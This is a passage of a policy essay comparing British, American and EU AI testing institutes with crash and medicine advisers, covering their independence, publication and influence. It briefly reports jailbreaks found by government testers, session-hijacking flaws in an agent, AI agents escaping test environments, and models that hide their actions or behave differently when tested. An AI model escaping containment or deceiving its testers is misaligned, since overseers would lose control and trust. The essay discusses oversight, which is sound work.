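Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that Britain should vet evaluators too. AISI would help set requirements for testing companies, especially those working on critical national infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service, which already checks laboratories and inspectors, would certify the companies that met them. This would need a political decision to widen AISI's remit, and it would give any future British regulator more testers to draw on. In both cases the government's experts would spend part of their time vetting evaluators, which takes fewer people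 than testing every model but still requires enough skill to notice a bad test.

### Two directors lost at CAISSI

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, became head of CAISSI, then called CAISI. The White House forced him out after four days. No official publicly explained why. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes his removal to his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. In February the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted the company after it refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

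A government may reasonably worry that a tester will favour a former employer, but it can keep him away from that company's models. If it excludes such people altogether, it loses many of the best candidates, because few people outside the leading companies have seen how those companies build and test their models. If the real objection was to a company that had defied the Pentagon, the removal would give other experts reason to choose their employers with politics in mind.

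Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months, and the administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Khanna's letter says Fall resigned, but later refers to reports that the White House had ousted both men. The evidence of an ousting is much stronger for Burns than for Fall.

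Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head. In mid-August Khanna wrote that a nomination was reportedly still several weeks away, and in November the Associated Press found that Raman still held both jobs. An acting head can keep tests running, but someone who also runs all of NIST has little time to fight for one small centre and little reason to risk his main job over one of its reports.

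The administration also gave CAISSI's work to others. In July the White House started a programme called Gold Eagle to coordinate reports of security flaws across federal agencies. The Commerce Department took part, but CAISSI did not.

### What CAISSI stopped publishing

The trouble over CAISSI's publications began in early June, and Budd sent his letter about it on 26 June. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put Trump's order into effect, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. The article's sources, unnamed people familiar with the matter, also said CAISSI was still testing models internally and that the White House had made it take down an announcement about working with Microsoft,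 Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

The White House did not deny any of this. A spokeswoman, Liz Huston, replied that "the entire administration is working closely together" and praised Cairncross.

Despite the halt, CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI later that month. Officials may have made exceptions for Chinese models, since bad news about them suits American policy. They may also have found it awkward to suppress the Kimi results, which AISI already had.

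Even the assessments of Chinese models became less complete. Under the administration's AI Action Plan, CAISI was to study whether these models repeat Communist Party talking points and publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna complained that the latest assessments had left this out, and asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick to explain by 1 September why the White House had blocked reports and removed the centre's leaders. There was no sign of a public reply by early December.

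CAISSI seems to have published no new assessment of a model since July. In mid-November the joint test of Kimi K3 was still the latest in NIST's list of AI news. The Associated Press went too far in writing that the centre had stopped publishing its research, because the government has still let its experts publish general advice to companies. In October CAISSI, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents get out of control during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. In November NIST published findings from a workshop on AI incidents that more than 400 people had attended, according to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

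Withholding findings can be justified. A report that a model can break into a certain kind of system might help attackers, and a short pause while agencies agreed on rules would be understandable. But the White House finished its framework by 1 August, and four months later the pause seemed to be continuing. Senator Budd, a Republican, accepted the need for secrecy about some threats and asked only that CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and warn American businesses about unsafe Chinese models. A Democratic congressman made a similar request, so it is hard to dismiss the complaint as partisan.

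CAISSI's formal role would allow it to be more open than it has been. NIST describes that role as leading unclassified evaluations, while the June order set up a separate classified process and let the NSA's director decide when to share its results. According to the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, some administration officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISSI was already doing. If CAISSI's unclassified results also stay private, outsiders gain little from splitting the work this way.

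### Who can dismiss, silence or overrule

In November the Associated Press reported that the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its offices, which the AP did not identify. The report relied on two unnamed former officials who knew of the conversations. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI and responded instead with a statement about Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on risks that he had commissioned. The claim fits the pattern since April, but two anonymous sources are thin evidence, and the arrangement may never have been put in writing.

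Critics fear that officials could soften or bury findings to please the industry. Others told the agency that being closer to Trump might bring CAISI more attention and money. Both could happen. With a formal reporting line, Congress at least knows whom to question, while officials with informal influence can shape a finding and later say the scientists decided alone.

| | AISI | CAISSI | AI Office |
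|---|---|---|---|
| Who can remove the head | The parent department, under civil service rules | The White House, as it did in April 2026 | The Commission, which can move its officials to other posts |
| Who can stop a publication | Ministers; secrecy agreements also limit what staff may disclose | The White House; the NSA's director for classified tests | The Commission, except where the law requires publication |
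| Who can change a finding | Senior officials, though their code requires them to present evidence accurately | Officials at NIST, the Commerce Department and the White House | Superiors in the Commission, before it makes a decision |

Nobody has produced evidence that an official at any of the three bodies changed a finding. The table shows who could change one and how weak the legal safeguards are.

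AISI's protection comes mostly from the ordinary rules for civil servants. Ministers can't simply dismiss an official whose results they dislike, and a statutory code requires officials to give ministers honest advice and not to ignore inconvenient facts. But the code protects individual scientists more than the institute. A minister could close AISI, cut its budget or merge it with another unit without new legislation, and no statute gives it a right to publish. Prime Minister Burnham had AISI publish a letter in November, and a prime minister could presumably also ask it to delay a report. The ministry also wants AI companies to invest in Britain, so it will sooner or later be tempted to seek such a delay.

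EU law strongly protects the Commission from outside pressure. The treaties require commissioners to be independent and forbid them to take instructions from any government. The European Parliament can remove the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, but it cannot remove the head of the AI Office alone. The AI Office has much less protection from pressure within the Commission. The AI Act forbids members of the scientific panel to take instructions from anyone, but the AI Office's officials work under superiors who can send back or shelve their drafts.

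Trade pressure can reach the EU AI Office without anyone giving it an illegal instruction. The commissioners who would fine an American AI developer also run the EU's trade negotiations with Washington, and they may decide that a fine would cost too much in tariffs. The pressure does not always work. In September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business despite earlier American threats, and Trump threatened trade retaliation the same day. But outsiders don't learn of a case that never reaches a decision, because the company has no reason to complain and nobody else has seen the draft.

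### What the law can protect

Legal powers over companies do not make experts independent of their own government. The AI Office has such powers, but it is part of the Commission. Binding powers may also attract interference, because politicians care more about a finding that can lead to a fine, a withdrawal or a blocked release. CAISI had no such powers, yet officials sought more control over it once models like Anthropic's Mythos had made its results important.

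A statute can help protect a body's independence, depending on its terms. In 2025 Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the official US employment figures, hours after it published weak ones. The law secured the bureau's existence but gave its commissioner little protection, because it let the president end the four-year term early.

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility has better protection, though it has no binding powers. It forecasts the public finances but cannot change a tax or stop a spending plan. The 2011 act that established it in law requires it to publish its reports and lets it decide how to do its work. The chancellor, whose plans it judges, needs the consent of a committee of MPs to appoint or dismiss its leading members. The government must also give it the information it needs.

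Parliament could give AISI similar protection without turning it into a regulator. Its director would serve a fixed term, which a minister could end early only with a committee's consent. The institute would decide when to publish, but a minister could withhold details that would help an attacker, and would have to tell the committee when doing so. The January 2025 promise to put AISI on a statutory footing could have meant protections like these, or only a provision stating that the institute exists.

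Statutory independence from ministers would leave AISI just as dependent on developers. The government must give the OBR its data, but companies can refuse to give AISI their models, so AISI would still need either their goodwill or a regulator able to order access. Independence would also cool AISI's relations with ministers, and officials may be slower to share secret intelligence with an institute whose reports they cannot control.

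## Whether advice without power changes decisions

An expert body that cannot give orders depends on others to act on its findings. Only the developer can repair a weak safeguard that AISI finds, and AISI's staff can only tell ministers about a danger larger than any one model. Developers have repaired many of the faults that government testers showed them, though in most of the public cases the repair suited the company. Ministers have listened too, but it is hard to find a decision they took because of AISI's advice. Advisers in transport and medicine have a much better record, partly because of the laws around them.

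### What developers did with the findings

Some of the best public evidence dates from September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described their work with AISI and CAISI. CAISI had found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to take over the agent's session and pose as the user on other websites. OpenAI wrote that it fixed both within one business day. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and the company changed software, filters or enforcement rules in response to some.

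Anthropic let the UK and US institutes attack early versions of the filters that stop its Claude models from giving dangerous answers. The testers found a general way around the filters, and Anthropic wrote that it then restructured its safeguards instead of just blocking that one method.

These cases show that a finding can change a product even when the tester has no power to require changes. They are weaker evidence about unwelcome findings. The companies described the cases themselves and chose the examples, and each had its own reasons to fix the faults, since hijacked accounts would drive customers away. Neither company described cancelling a launch, or delaying one for long, because of a government test. Advice that is expensive to follow would be a harder test of the institutes' influence.

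Companies have also released models with unfixed weaknesses. In November 2024, about a month after Anthropic launched an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the British and American institutes reported on their joint tests of the model. The American testers had got round its built-in safeguards in most cases. A year later, the safeguards of every system AISI had tested could still be bypassed in some way, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The safeguards had improved, though. AISI's testers took only minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, in an older model but several hours in a newer one, which the government described as a roughly 40-fold improvement.

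AISI's reports probably contributed to this, but so did the companies' own testers, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. Safeguards that take several hours of skilled work to break would not stop a determined attacker, but the companies alone decided whether that was enough, and they released their models. That wasn't necessarily wrong, because a company that waited until no expert could break its safeguards might never release anything.

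A tester also cannot prevent harms that it does not test for. In the House of Commons in May 2026, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained that AISI's pre-release work had not stopped Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, from producing over 3 million sexualised images. According to Westminster Brief, the minister replied that a number of those images were already illegal and that the government would enforce the law. He did not say whether AISI had tested Grok. AISI concentrates on security dangers such as weapons and cyber-attacks, so the images may have been outside its tests.

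AISI could show its influence much better by publishing yearly totals of the faults it reported, those companies fixed before release, those they fixed later and those they left unfixed. The "dozens of vulnerabilities" its admirers praise it for finding don't show how many were fixed. Yearly totals would not identify individual companies, which the government declined to do in January 2026. When an MP asked which companies had given AISI early access to their latest models, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models being tested.

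### The letter of 29 November

Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) is the most prominent advice AISI has given a government. The two directors dated it 29 November, and Downing Street published it the next day. Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026) reports that they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

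They gave two main reasons, which Reuters quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. First, AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, so the prospect of systems improving themselves without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". Second, there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. They also warned that signs of self-improvement might appear only once it had begun, according to a Politico report cited in UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*.

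This was a new kind of advice for AISI. When it published its first trends report in December 2025, the government stressed that the report was not a prediction and was not meant to make policy recommendations. Eleven months later, AISI's directors told the prime minister what might happen next. Their wording was careful, but a minister would struggle to use "highly uncertain" and "could". Someone who thinks the chance of losing control is 5% could have written that sentence, and so could someone who thinks it is 50%, but they would probably want different policies. A range of probabilities would have given Burnham more information, though it might have seemed more precise than the directors' knowledge allowed.

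The warning about late signs is a problem for the government's policy of gathering evidence before it regulates. The evidence may appear only after the process has started, so ministers who wait for it could be too late. Ministers would have to either act on a judgement presented as highly uncertain or knowingly accept the risk.

Burnham handled this uncertainty more carefully than some other evidence. On 30 November he read the words "though remain highly uncertain" aloud to the Liaison Committee of senior MPs. In the same hearing he discussed a cyber-attack that had forced some of the welfare ministry's online services offline the week before. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that he first said the attack's speed and nature indicated that the attackers had used AI tools, and later in the same answer said that "we are confirming"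 it. Downing Street kept to the weaker wording that day, but its press release on the hearing left out the AISI directors' doubts and quoted Burnham as saying that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point".

### What Burnham had already planned

The order of events makes it doubtful that the letter caused much of what Burnham announced the next day: the Cabinet committee, the planned "Manchester Compact" and the call for international agreement on four guardrails.

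He had promised the UN General Assembly on 22 September to put AI "at the heart" of the G20 presidency and work towards a single set of global principles and standards, according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary until the summer, told Politico that the government had discussed the idea before Burnham took office in July. AISI's work on standards had also begun before then, since the government was already planning in April to publish best practice on testing models.

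The letter was also partly Burnham's idea. According to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of Politico's report, a source said that after the attack on the welfare ministry he asked AISI to set out its gravest concerns in time for his appearance before the MPs. He spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter was dated. Some officials cynically thought he needed news for a 90-minute hearing, which his allies deny.

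Several measures clearly came from elsewhere. The attack itself led Burnham to order an investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences. The £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils came from the Budget. The origin of the Cabinet committee is less clear. In July Burnham had given Narayan a seat in the Cabinet and set up an AI Taskforce under the former science minister Patrick Vallance. The taskforce reports to Burnham and took over responsibility for AISI, according to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026). A committee chaired by Burnham was a natural next step, but there was no public sign of it before the letter.

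The letter most plausibly influenced the wording of the guardrails. Burnham's September speech already dealt with transparency and access, but the demand that people be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in was new, or at least far more prominent, and it matches the directors' main worry. However, one of Politico's sources said that Burnham's team worked on the four principles hurriedly over the weekend of the letter, when he was also talking to company heads about the same subject.

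A letter can matter even if its recipient asked for it. Burnham could request this one only because Britain had an institute that had tested the models for three years, and AISI's directors were free to tell him that the danger was small. According to Manthorpe's *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, AI was "not a priority" for him before he took office. His colleagues told Politico that accumulating reports on how fast AI was developing changed his mind, rather than any single event. Foreign leaders, intelligence officials and King Charles also pressed him. AISI's trends report and briefings presumably influenced him too, but nobody can separate their effect from that of the other influences. Tom Ough of UnHerd thought it had taken both the attack and the letter to get him "truly exercised", according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*.

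Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed Burnham's principle the same day and said that it "needs real mechanisms behind it". Burnham announced no mechanisms that bind developers. He offered companies independent testing, which AISI was already doing.

His plan also depends on governments he can't command. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reported that in early September all the G20 members, including Britain, backed American-led principles that favour existing regulators and rules about demonstrated harms over hypothetical risks. The danger in AISI's letter is hypothetical in this sense. The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026) reported that President Trump called worries about AI a "hoax" at the same UN meeting, hours before Burnham spoke. Officials don't expect serious talks on the compact until 2027, although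 Burnham told MPs that waiting for the summit that November would be too late. Burnham has accepted AISI's advice, but like AISI he can only try to persuade other governments. He has more control at home, where his government can introduce a bill whenever it likes.

### Crash investigators who can only recommend

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) shows how much a body can achieve through recommendations. Since 1967 it has investigated civil aviation accidents and serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It cannot write a safety rule, fine an airline or ground an aircraft. It has issued more than 15,000 safety recommendations to regulators, companies and others, and it reports that recipients have adopted more than 80% of them.

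The board calculates that figure itself. It reads each recipient's reply, judges whether the action was acceptable, and then closes the recommendation. An alternative that achieves the same purpose counts as acceptable. The rate excludes recommendations still under discussion. If the board issued 100 recommendations, closed 66 as acceptable and 14 as unacceptable, and still had 20 open, it would report a rate of 82.5% (66 out of 80), although only 66% of its recommendations had led to acceptable action. The rate also counts all closed recommendations equally, whether they call for a new warning label or a redesigned aircraft tail.

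Sound advice can take decades to change decisions when the adviser has no power to enforce it. After two trains collided at Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended automatic systems that stop a train before a collision. Railways objected to the cost for decades. Congress did not act on the advice until a collision in Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people in September 2008. The following month it made the systems compulsory on many lines, and the railways finished installing them at the end of 2020.

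The NTSB can't require anyone to act on its reports, but its investigators can enter an accident site, seize wreckage and records, and issue subpoenas. Manufacturers and airlines help establish the facts, and the law bars the use of the board's reports in lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for them to be frank. AISI is usually called an advisory body like the NTSB, but it can't compel a company to hand over evidence. A law that gave AISI only this power would leave its conclusions purely advisory.

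### Advice on medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a medicine, and in difficult cases it asks committees of outside specialists for advice. The committees discuss the evidence in public and vote on questions that the FDA has written. The FDA does not have to follow their advice.

In a 2019 study in the *Milbank Quarterly*, Zhang, Schwartz and Ross examined all 376 FDA advisory committee meetings with a vote from 2008 to 2015, covering medicines, devices and other products. The FDA's final action differed from the committee's recommendation in 22% of cases, and in three-quarters of those the agency was stricter than its advisers.

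A 2023 study by Daval and colleagues in *JAMA Health Forum* covered only committees on human drugs, from 2010 to 2021, and found that the FDA's action matched 88% of the votes. The agency approved new drugs after 97% of favourable votes but refused them after only 67% of unfavourable ones. It therefore approved a third of the drugs that committees had voted against, which the 88% figure alone does not show. The two studies cover different products and years, so the higher agreement in the second does not mean that the FDA became more likely to follow advice.

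The FDA's best-known departure from its advisers shows that published advice can influence other decisions even when the regulator ignores it. In November 2020 an advisory committee considered aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. On the main question of whether the evidence was good enough, ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. The FDA approved the drug the following June on different grounds, and three advisers resigned. Several large hospitals then refused to give it to patients, and Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, paid for it almost only within clinical trials. Biogen discontinued the drug in 2024. The hospitals and Medicare could judge the FDA's decision because they could read its advisers' views. Banks and government departments that buy AI models would benefit in the same way from AISI's findings about a particular model,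 but they rarely see them.

In Europe, a committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses a new medicine and gives an opinion, and the European Commission then makes a decision that binds the whole EU. The committee recommended 114 medicines in 2024, of which 46 contained a new active substance. The Commission nearly always agrees. It has sometimes sent an opinion back, as in 2024, when the committee wanted to end the authorisation of Translarna, a medicine for a muscle-wasting disease. The committee repeated its advice, and the Commission followed it in 2025. A count of final decisions would record this as agreement, but a count of opinions accepted the first time would not.

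The Commission therefore has formal authority, but the committee has most of the real authority. The AI Office also prepares decisions for the Commission to sign, but the Commission can depart from its drafts more easily. The EMA is a separate agency and publishes a summary of each opinion before the Commission decides, so outsiders can see when the Commission departs from it, and the law requires the Commission to give detailed reasons. The AI Office's drafts stay inside the Commission, and a commissioner can have one changed without explaining the change to outsiders.

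Medicines law also puts the burden of proof on the company, which must supply the evidence and may not sell a new medicine until the authorities approve it. If assessors told the EMA that there was "no reliable evidence" that a medicine was safe, its committee would recommend refusal. AISI's directors used the same words about the safety techniques that companies rely on for future models, but no company had to change its plans.

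### Why the older bodies were heard

These bodies have little in common scientifically, but they all publish their advice, and in each case the law requires someone to respond to it and gives someone the power to act on it. The AI bodies mostly lack these conditions.

| | Does it publish its advice? | Must anyone answer? | Can a regulator act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Yes, along with the replies | The US transportation secretary, within 90 days | Yes, for example the aviation regulator |
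| FDA committees | Yes, they vote in public | The FDA must record the reasons for its decision | Yes, the FDA |
| EMA | Yes, before the decision | The Commission must explain any departure | Yes, the Commission |
| AISI | Trends, and sometimes findings on a named model | Nobody | No |
| CAISSI | Little on named models since June 2026 | Nobody | Only indirectly, through laws such as export control |
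| EU scientific panel | It need not publish its alerts | The Commission need not act on an alert | Yes, the Commission |

The regulator that a Commons committee proposed in November would fill the biggest gap for AISI. A duty on developers to answer AISI's findings would be much easier to create, because it needs no new regulator. Parliament could require a developer to reply within 90 days, giving reasons if it did nothing, and let AISI publish the number of refusals. A company that had fixed the fault could comply easily, but one that had ignored a serious warning would find the duty awkward. Like any publication, it would make some developers warier of inviting AISI in. Ministers could also commit to answering AISI's formal advice to them. Burnham reacted quickly to the letter, but he did not have to say which of its points he accepted.

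Publication helps only if the experts control it. CAISI published assessments until the White House stopped most of them, and then its advice had no public effect. The NTSB is an independent agency with its own legal duty to report, and the FDA's committees meet in the open, so an official could not hide their views without the public noticing.

Accidents also helped, because a crash shows everyone that a warning was right and leaves wreckage that helps investigators find the cause. AI has begun to have visible accidents, such as the agents that escaped from test environments in 2026. If Politico's source is right, the attack on the welfare ministry did more than any report to make Burnham treat the subject as urgent. But AI accidents are harder to learn from. Days after the attack, the public did not know whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself. Shortly before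 it, the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on cyber-attacks, had said that the AI-assisted attacks it was seeing did not exploit new kinds of weakness. Those attacks were therefore a reason to repair old software faster, but poor evidence about whether AI systems might one day escape human control.

### What a high adoption rate can hide

Adoption rate is a poor target for an advisory body because advisers can raise it by proposing only what others will accept. Suppose a safety board has 100 useful measures to propose and expects regulators to resist 40 of them. If it recommends the other 60 and regulators adopt 50, its adoption rate is 83%. If it recommends all 100 and regulators adopt the same 50 plus 10 of the 40, the rate falls to 60%, although the public is safer.

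The NTSB has not always avoided recommendations likely to be refused, or it would have dropped automatic train control in the 1970s. Unlike a regulator, it does not have to weigh the cost of its recommendations, and its legal existence is not at risk if many are refused. AISI is more exposed, since ministers could close it without legislation and companies could stop inviting it. If a company followed all of AISI's advice, outsiders would not know whether AISI had been persuasive or had withheld its most demanding advice.

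Whoever asks the questions also influences how often advice is followed. The FDA chooses which drugs go to a committee and writes the questions for it. Daval and colleagues found that committees had discussed 55% of the new drugs approved in 2010 but only 6% of those approved in 2021. The agency could agree with its advisers as often as before while consulting them about far fewer drugs. Burnham likewise asked AISI for its gravest concerns at a time that suited him. If a prime minister consults an institute only when he wants to act, it will seem influential, but he may never hear what it thinks when he would rather not act.

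The European Commission agrees with the EMA's advice partly because of how the system is set up. National medicines regulators choose most members of the EMA's committee, and governments can comment on the Commission's draft decisions. Many of those who might object have therefore taken part in the science. AISI's advice goes to companies and ministers who had no part in producing it and may not share its assumptions, so AISI would probably achieve less than the EMA has, even with better laws.

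### Judging a disaster that has not happened

Most of what these bodies advise on has already happened to someone. The NTSB usually starts from a crash. The FDA and the EMA start from trials, which tell them something even about rare harms. If a medicine seriously injures one patient in 1,000, the chance that a trial with 3,000 patients will miss the injury completely is:

0.999^3000 ≈ 5%

Drug assessors can calculate how much a trial may have missed, and doctors' reports after approval will correct some of their mistakes. No comparable trial exists for the loss of control over a self-improving AI system. Experts can test parts of the problem, such as whether a model hides what it is doing or behaves differently when it recognises a test. AISI does some of this work, but conclusions about the whole problem still depend heavily on judgement.

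This affects how a minister should interpret the 97% and 80% figures. Regulators mostly follow expert advice on medicines and crashes because the advisers have been right many times about similar cases, and the regulators can check their reasoning. Nobody has yet been proved right or wrong about an AI catastrophe, so AISI has no such record. Even the NTSB, with its long record, could not draw Congress's attention to train collisions until one killed 25 people. A warning about an unprecedented event will probably meet more resistance, and if it is correct there may be no chance to learn from the accident afterwards.

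AISI could still earn some trust on near-term questions. It already estimates how quickly the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete unaided is growing, and has revised that estimate as newer models appeared, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. If its directors published probabilities for what models will be able to do in six months, ministers could compare the forecasts with the results twice a year. Good forecasts about cyber tasks would not prove that AISI was right about losing control of AI, but repeatedly poor ones would give a minister a better reason to discount its larger warnings than the fact that nothing had gone wrong yet.
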